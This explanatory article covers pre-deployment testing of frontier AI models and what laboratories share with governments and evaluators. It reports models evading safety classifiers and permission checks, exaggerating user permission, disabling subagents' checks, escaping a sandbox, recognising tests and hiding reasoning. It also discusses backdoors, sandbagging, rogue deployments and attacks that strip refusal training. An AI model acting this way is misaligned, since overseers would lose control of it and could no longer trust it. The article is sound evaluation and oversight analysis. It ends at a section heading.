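# Pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models and the sharing of laboratories' private data with governments and researchers

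## What laboratories know about their models and who asks to see it

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called laboratories, and they do much of this testing themselves. Governments, nonprofit evaluators and academic researchers also test models, but before a release they can test only what a laboratory gives them access to. Laboratories also hold information that nobody could reconstruct from the finished model, including test scores for unreleased models, training records, logs of how their own staff use the models, and incident reports.

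Outsiders rarely get even a description of this material. One appeared in the autumn of 2026, after METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models) spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the material the team reviewed: internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power used in training, staffing data, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

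### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is an example. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing.

In one pre-deployment evaluation, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could. A *system card* is the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. This one is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in it.

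*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the laboratory's own staff and systems, often before release and sometimes without one. For instance, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to move large codebases during prerelease testing.

The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which ordinary users often cannot see. If a model fails a chemistry question but its chain of thought contains the right answer and a decision to withhold it, the tester can tell that the model refused rather than lacked the knowledge. A *helpful-only version* of a model lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran its test of automated influence campaigns on the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, because testers learn little about a model's skill at a task it declines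 to do. *Elicitation* is the whole effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, added tools, further training and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation may lead to a *false negative*, in which a test misses a dangerous capability the model has.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three depths:

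- With *black-box* access a tester sees only inputs and outputs. The tester might pose 500 hacking problems and mark the answers.
- With *grey-box* access the tester also sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it could have written next.
- With *white-box* access the tester sees everything, including the weights (the numbers that training sets and that make the model what it is), and can retrain the model. A tester could search for the internal pattern that accompanies lying, then suppress it and watch what changes.

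The depth of access does not depend on the version of the model. A tester with a helpful-only version and its full chain of thought still has black-box access in this scheme.

### One model from training to release

A laboratory's staff commonly use a new model for several weeks before outside testers get access, and the model goes on sale a few weeks after that. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers normally use models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published its *System Card* (2026) for the model six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI reported six months of safety work before it released GPT-4.

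| Date | The laboratory knows | A government tester knows | A contracted evaluator knows | The public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: training ends | What went into the training, how scores rose along the way, what odd behaviour appeared | Usually nothing; now and then the results of testing an early version | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March: staff begin to use it | How the model does at real work, what it breaks, whether it speeds up research | The same as before | Nothing, unless its people already work inside the laboratory | Nothing |
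| 6 April: outside testers see it | Results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities | Its own results in fields such as hacking and biology | Its own results from a short test, and whatever the laboratory chooses to explain | Rumours |
| 27 April: customers get it | What customers do with the model, and how the next one is coming along | Its own results, which it may keep confidential | Its own results, of which it publishes what its agreement allows | The system card, and the model behind its safeguards |

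The laboratory's head start begins before the first of these dates, because developers save and test snapshots of a model during training. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview concerned Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before giving the model to staff at large. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic did not have to tell anyone outside the company that the review was happening or what would have counted as failing it.

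During internal use the columns lie furthest apart. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, group the missing information under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. One might reply that a model nobody can buy is nobody else's business. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) has the better of that argument, I think most readers will agree,

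 because internal use comes upstream of release. A laboratory that applies its best model to AI research is shaping what everybody else will get next, and how soon.

Laboratories may never release some of their models to the public. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant said laboratories would likely train a large model, hold it back, and use it to produce the cheaper models they sell. The sample is small, but if the half who expected laboratories to keep these models are right, tests tied to release dates would miss the models that are most important to test.

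Outside testers who are given access can still have little time to use it. The British government's institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a study of access by Charnock and colleagues. Sometimes a government gets no access before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give the same institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026. Two months later, the system card for Mythos 5.2 included a section on the institute's testing, according to the list of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

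Releasing a model only partly closes the gap between what the laboratory knows about it and what outsiders know. Customers of Fable 5.2 use the same underlying model as the vetted organisations that have Mythos 5.2, but with stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so their experience is a poor guide to what the model could do without those safeguards. Staff also have access to newer models than the public does. The 5.1 and 5.2 releases were only ten weeks apart, so if Anthropic followed its usual practice, its engineers were already working with 5.2 while outsiders were still assessing 5.1.

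### Who asks, and what each wants

Regulators and government testers want to know whether a particular model is safe to release. They need the answer by a deadline and can receive it in confidence. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that concentrates on national security, does the testing. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has the broader aim of giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

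To measure how fast AI is progressing, forecasters need a series of model scores over time, including scores for unreleased models. They also need figures for computing power and staff to work out why the rate of progress changes. METR used data of this kind to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A government tester could clear each of those models for release without learning about that trend.

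To check a laboratory's claims, academic researchers need mundane but decisive details, such as whether the company tested a specially trained variant of the model and which sampling settings it used. They also need access to a model after its successor is released, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that the company has withdrawn. Unlike regulators, researchers gain little from confidential answers, because other researchers must also be able to see the evidence.

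METR, which evaluates laboratories' models, describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is accompanied by a list of 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, which shows its dependence on the companies. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which let anyone download their models' weights.

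Laboratories want to protect secrets from competitors, but this conflicts with their aim of convincing customers and governments that they act in good faith. The second aim has some influence, since companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires, and they probably wouldn't if they saw no benefit.

### From voluntary commitments to two institutes

Outside testing began before the creation of the government bodies that now do much of it. METR's first listed evaluation, of GPT-4 and an early Claude, dates from March 2023. That July, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including internal and external security testing before release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same year. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden's October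 2023 executive order on AI.

The American institute reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety. The announcement covered access to models and joint research but did not mention training records or data on internal use. Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the Commerce Department turned the American one into CAISI in June. Testing continued, and CAISI has since run more than 40 evaluations and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access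 to AI models*.

### Sharing a model, information or conclusions

A laboratory can let outsiders run its model, give them information about it, or release a conclusion without the evidence behind it. People on all sides tend to call each of these "access", which makes it hard to tell what a laboratory has agreed to.

The 2024 agreements were mainly about sharing models, but a tester who has a model and no information about it can easily misread a result. If the model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may be unable to answer, or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message) may include an instruction not to. A tester who has not seen the system prompt may be unable to tell which. Conversely, an evaluator who has read the entire training dataset but cannot examine the model's internals can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a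 particular trigger sets off.

A laboratory that shares only a conclusion may reveal very little. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. This was useful because a contradiction would have been alarming, but METR could not learn from it what the internal results were or how good the tests behind them were.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined all three kinds of sharing in a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and supplied non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its findings after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. It concluded that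 internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust.

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to routinely examine laboratories' confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Because readers cannot check the evidence themselves, whether they should rely on the conclusions depends on the auditor's competence and independence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the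 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. A risk report is a laboratory's periodic written case about the risks of its models. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report for August 2026, while the public had a redacted one. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside readers can learn that two well-informed parties disagreed, and roughly where, but cannot examine the redacted evidence to decide which was right.

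## How a laboratory tests a model before release

Before releasing a model, staff at Anthropic pick a version of it, compare its abilities with danger thresholds the company wrote down in advance, check its behaviour and safeguards, and then decide whether to sell it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough to follow these steps in order.

### Picking a version

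A model changes throughout its training, so testers have to choose which saved snapshots to test. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier ones. Early tests give the company time to react, but they measure a model that will change before customers get it.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of the biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, so that refusals would not lower them. The snapshot still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspected that its scientific weaknesses, such as presenting guesses as dose figures, were somewhat worse than those of the released model. If the snapshot was weaker at biology, the scores understate the released model's risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the mismatch modestly lowered its confidence.

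Outside testers have the same problem and less control over it. METR (2026) dates its observations on the next model, Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released it. The observations are of a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and they cannot cover any changes Anthropic made between that date and the release.

### Setting the thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which the laboratory must respond, for instance with stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded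 team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

The threshold for automated AI research is met if either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress is speeding up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI. The company also assesses the risk that a model pursues aims of its own. This assessment has no pass mark and applies to any model that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that has some capacity to act alone and hide what it is doing. Anthropic already counts Mythos 5.1 among such models, so it has to estimate how large the risk is.

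No test measures conditions like these directly. Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for individual tests, but it treats a score above the threshold only as "notable", and it has no formula for deciding when a set of notable scores amounts to CB-2. After reading the biology results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz complained that the scores had risen again and Anthropic had not said what score would have been high enough.

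### Getting the most out of the model

For the biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave experts a version with extended thinking, web search and research tools, and had them develop catastrophic scenarios with it. The experts scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Scores that far apart probably reflect differences between the users as well as the model's ability.

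Another exercise used a harmless task as a stand-in for weapons work. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and the other three were general microbiologists. If the generalists did as well as the specialists, the model was presumably supplying the missing expertise. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists still had a modest advantage because they noticed technical details, including a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

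Elicitation can fail in automated tests too. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, the model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the newer model may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget, but doubted that this affected the score much. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treated the result as evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them.

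### Tests near their ceiling

Better elicitation does not help when a test is too easy. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research skill on the model because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

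On a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean the score had no consequence, and only a harder test could change that. Outside evaluators also run out of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

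Other tests lose their value because the scoring is unreliable. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grader may reject workable approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

### Safeguards on and off

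A laboratory needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what someone could do if they stole it or jailbroke it (talked it past its restrictions), and with safeguards to learn what an ordinary customer could do. Anthropic states in the system card whether it used Mythos or the more restricted Fable for each test.

Readers who overlook that label can overestimate a product's risks or underestimate a model's abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in the product. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison, but a real attacker would also face those safeguards. The benchmark scores on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* come from runs with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so they may understate the underlying model's abilities.

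Laboratories test a model's safeguards by having people try to break them. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in tests by its own staff and outside testers. How reassuring that is depends on how skilled the testers were and how much time they spent. The company seems to have agreed, since it set the classifiers that screen conversations about hacking to be overcautious and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

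### Tests of behaviour

Staff also check whether the model lies, exceeds its instructions or evades oversight, partly through an automated audit and partly by monitoring the model while employees use it. In this monitoring, Anthropic occasionally found Mythos 5.1 getting past safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes after it had exaggerated what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it launched subagents (helper programs that do part of a job) with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. Separately, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it.

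During the audit, the model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly, a problem that monitoring of real work largely avoids. Anthropic looks for this by reading the model's internal activity and scoring each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity connects awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make it look safer than it is, or whether the awareness affects only trivial choices, in which case 43% is not very alarming.

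### The decision

These are the main decisions that Anthropic reached on Mythos 5.1:

| Risk | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Virology scores above the marks; useful help to experts | Treated as crossed, as a precaution, with safeguards to match |
| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | No expert gave the top score; few new ideas, poor strategic judgment | Not crossed, but with wider safeguards than weaker models have |
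| Automated AI research | Staff experience; no sustained doubling of pace | Not crossed |
| Misaligned behaviour | Rare evasion of controls; somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models | Risk "low", where it had once been "very low" |

Anthropic relied mainly on judgment for the two rows marked "not crossed". For CB-2, it weighed weaknesses that experts had described, such as the model converging on the same design however they prompted it. For AI research, the most important factor was that employees had used the model extensively in their own work and did not think it was close to replacing staff, especially senior staff. Many of the figures on research speed were too sensitive to publish.

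Ten weeks later the company again found that Mythos 5.2 fell short of both thresholds. In the new biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agreed about CB-2 but objected to the decision on AI research. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The outcome depended on how Anthropic, which had a product ready to sell, interpreted an estimate so close to the threshold of 2. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

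### The system card and the records behind it

Laboratories write system cards quickly, and some mistakes are published. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the model name on figures in three sections. It made a more important correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication, clarifying that its attempts to break its monitoring system had covered one key component and not the full system. The first version could have given readers too much confidence in the monitoring.

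Even an accurate card contains only a small part of what the laboratory knows. For METR's review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers and an interview. The table lists the main records that training and testing produce, and follows Anthropic's practice where laboratories differ.

| Record | When it exists | Normally published? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | From the first snapshots | No, though Anthropic has discussed two such models under code names |
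| Dates of internal deployment | From the day staff get the model | Rarely; Anthropic gave the date for Mythos Preview |
| Computing power used | Throughout training | No |
| Training logs | Throughout training | No, apart from summaries of odd behaviour |
| Safeguard test results | Before release, and afterwards as new jailbreaks appear | In summary, in the system card |
| Incident logs | From the first tests and staff use | A selection, often without details |
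| Staff surveys | Whenever the laboratory runs one | Rarely; METR reviewed Anthropic's in confidence |
| Measures of research speed | Continuously, with some lag | Partly; Anthropic redacts many of them |

### What the safety policies promise

A laboratory could commit in its safety policy to publishing more of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations from the policy and the reasoning for the score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

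The study counts transparency as part of governance, along with audits, board oversight and decision-making. The median score for governance was 20%, while combining the companies' best commitments would earn 75%. This gap was the widest in the study, so most companies could evidently promise more than they have. Existing promises are often hard to enforce. Companies write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and some have weakened their policies without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

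The scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company with good practices but a vague policy scores badly, while a well-written policy scores well even if the company ignores it. The paper also acknowledges that low scores may be natural for a young industry measured against older ones. Neither caveat helps an outsider determine which results a company must share.

### The objection from internal use

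A company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before its release, a period that test results published on release day would not cover. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (dated 17 January 2025 on METR's *Updates* page), METR argued that testing tied to release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, unlike a car, which mainly endangers people once somebody drives it and so can sensibly be crash-tested before sale. Spies or criminals could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. METR compared developing such a model to research on dangerous pathogens, where scientists must take strong precautions long before anyone uses the results.

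The risk of theft begins earliest and is the hardest to undo. A company can withdraw a model from customers or staff, but somebody may steal the weights any time after training. METR therefore wanted laboratories to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security and monitoring, disclosure of how companies handle these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered tests before release necessary to guard against misuse by customers.

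The monitoring of Mythos 5.1 gives the argument some support, since the model was already getting around controls when only staff and testers had access to it. A test on release day would have been too late to warn of this behaviour. The behaviour led to nothing catastrophic, and the model had no evident aim beyond its task.

Anthropic has since moved part of its assessment earlier, as with the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on reviews before internal deployment. The company issues these reports on a schedule separate from model releases, so they can cover models that a release-triggered procedure would miss. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including two that it has no plans to release. California also requires large developers to cover internal use in their published safety policies.

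Testing held before staff receive a model cannot draw on researchers' experience of working with it. That experience was Anthropic's best evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers.

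## How the depth of access changes what an outside test finds

Anthropic could check its test scores for Mythos 5.1 against its researchers' daily experience of the model, but outside testers have to judge a model from what the company gives them. Charnock and colleagues divide what testers are given into time, information about the model, and access to the model itself, which ranges from black-box to white-box. A company can provide a lot of one and little of another, so two evaluations that both count as pre-deployment testing may have little in common.

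### What each addition allows

A company can provide some of the most useful additions without giving testers more than black-box access. A helpful-only version of the model, its raw chain of thought, and a way to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers all help testers tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to. Snapshots from earlier in training let testers see how the model's behaviour has changed.

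Grey-box access reduces random error. To write each word, a model computes a probability for every possible next word, then usually draws one at random. A black-box tester sees only the word drawn and has to repeat the question many times to estimate the probabilities. A tester who can read the *log-probabilities* (the logarithms of those probabilities) gets them from a single run. If a dangerous one-word answer has a 5% chance, one black-box attempt will probably miss it, but the log-probabilities will show it.

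*Fine-tuning* is further training on a small set of examples. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access when the tester supplies only the examples. A tester might train a model on a few hundred virology answers of the kind it normally refuses to give. If the model then does well on virology questions that the examples did not cover, it very probably had the knowledge already, because a few hundred examples can't teach much virology.

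With white-box access, a tester can read and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while handling a request. The tester also gets *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in any of those numbers, or in the weights, would change the output. A tester can use gradients to search systematically for whatever brings out bad behaviour, while a black-box tester has to guess at prompts. These methods are best suited to finding things a model does not show in ordinary use, such as a backdoor or *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, since the tester may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

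Information about the model mostly helps testers avoid misinterpreting their results. If the training data included tasks much like the ones in the test, a high score may not carry over to other work, and a tester who doesn't know this will overestimate the model. A tester can also underestimate a model by using poor *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools and feeding the results back to it. The system tested may then be weaker than the one customers will get. With access to the company's own results, the tester could see that a score was suspiciously low.

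Time limits what testers can do with their access. In three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the version being tested no longer resembles the one it releases.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, which they propose as an interpretation of "appropriate access", a phrase the EU leaves undefined. Each level includes everything in the one before.

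| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with snapshots, helpful-only version, chain of thought, and filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's examples, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
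| AL3 | All activations and gradients, choice of training objective, direct access to filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Many evaluators have had less access than AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less time than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, but as of January 2026 they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further.

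The dimensions of access only partly make up for one another. Log-probabilities can save a hurried tester some time because each run yields more information, but extensive documentation is of little use to a tester who has four days to read it.

### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a hacking test but refuses half of the tasks, including half of those it can do. It will score 30% (0.6 × 0.5). If the danger threshold is 50%, the tester will report that the model is well below it, although its real ability is above it.

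Suppose a model can do 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 50 of the 100. If it refuses openly, the tester can leave out the refused tasks and still get a score of 60%, as long as the refusals are spread evenly across the tasks it can and can't do. They probably won't be, because safety training targets the most harmful requests. The score on the remaining 50 tasks could be anywhere from 20% (if the model could have done everything it refused) to 100% (if it refused all 40 tasks it couldn't do). If the model instead gives deliberately weak answers, the tester can't even count the refusals. A helpful-only version removes most of this uncertainty.

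In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, independent testers could either count a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the older model answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions, and the firm included those answers in the score. The score describes fairly well what a customer gets, but it is a less reliable guide to Fable 5's own knowledge of science, which would matter to somebody worried about biological weapons.

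The second calculation concerns rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester has to bring that figure down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

trials, or roughly 3 divided by p. For behaviour that occurs once in 100 trials, the answer is 299. For one in 1,000 it is about 3,000, and for one in 10,000 about 30,000.

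Those numbers are manageable when each trial is a short question, but much harder to reach when each is a long agent task. If a run takes eight hours and the company allows 20 at once, a tester running them around the clock for ten days can complete 600. If the behaviour never appears, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 200. A model that sabotaged one job in 1,000 would more likely than not show no incidents in such a test, and then sabotage jobs regularly once customers were giving it millions of them.

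Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found evasions of safety controls in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, an outsider sampling outputs at random from the same work would have needed at least 30,000 of them for a good chance of seeing one. Anthropic found them because its staff were already using the model heavily. Access to log-probabilities would not have helped the outsider much, because they give the odds of a particular string of words, and there are countless ways to write a program that evades a permission check.

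The formula and the extra trials also depend on the test resembling real use. A backdoor triggered by a certain phrase will never activate in trials that lack the phrase, however many are run.

### Attacks through the model's internals

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box audits, partly because of this coverage problem. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of the argument, testers can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they think of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Casper and colleagues thought companies could allow deeper tests without giving away their models, either on company premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

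Che and colleagues supplied more direct evidence in 2025, using models whose weights anyone can download. In this kind of testing, the attacker manipulates the model's internals rather than trying to talk it into misbehaving. One method alters the activations while the model is running, and another changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning away the training that makes the model refuse. Such attacks can bring out dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss.

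A capability that can be reached only by tampering with a model's internals can still be dangerous. Today's customers can't reach it by typing, but a thief who has the weights can tamper with them at leisure, and someone may later find a prompt that has the same effect. For a company deciding how well to guard its weights, the result of the internal attack is therefore more relevant than the result of testing with prompts.

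The published evidence comes from open models, so it is uncertain how much the results for the best closed models would change with deeper access. Casper also co-wrote the access taxonomy, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of the idea. There is still reason to expect a difference, because a white-box tester can run every black-box test and others too. Given enough time, the extra access can only add to what the tester finds.

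### Models that recognise a test

When METR examined GPT-5 in August 2025, it could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and it found that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested. A tester who saw only the answers would have had no direct sign of this, and might have assumed that a model that behaved well in the test would behave well elsewhere. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

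Reading a model's reasoning catches this only when the model writes it down. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) compared models' answers to pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asked separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, apparently because they were biased towards yes and made up the reasons afterwards. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. However, the questions gave the models no incentive to hide anything, so the low rates are limited evidence about a model that has one.

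Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at doing this and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at controlling its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. Testers who had relied on that model's reasoning could only learn afterwards that they should have trusted it less.

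Activations let evaluators examine a model without relying on its written reasoning, and Anthropic uses them in its audits to look for choices influenced by the model's awareness that it is being tested. The share of transcripts with such a choice was 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5, then 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema finds the meaning of these percentages unclear because the system card has confusing wording and incomplete results. In June, Anthropic used similar methods on Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive.

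An outside tester who could read only the model's chain of thought could not have checked either finding. With white-box access, the tester could suppress the internal pattern associated with the model suspecting a test, rerun the audit and count how many choices changed. This would be a first step towards the estimate of the effect on behaviour that Cheema found missing. However, suppressing one pattern may disturb others, and the tester may misinterpret the activations.

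### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1

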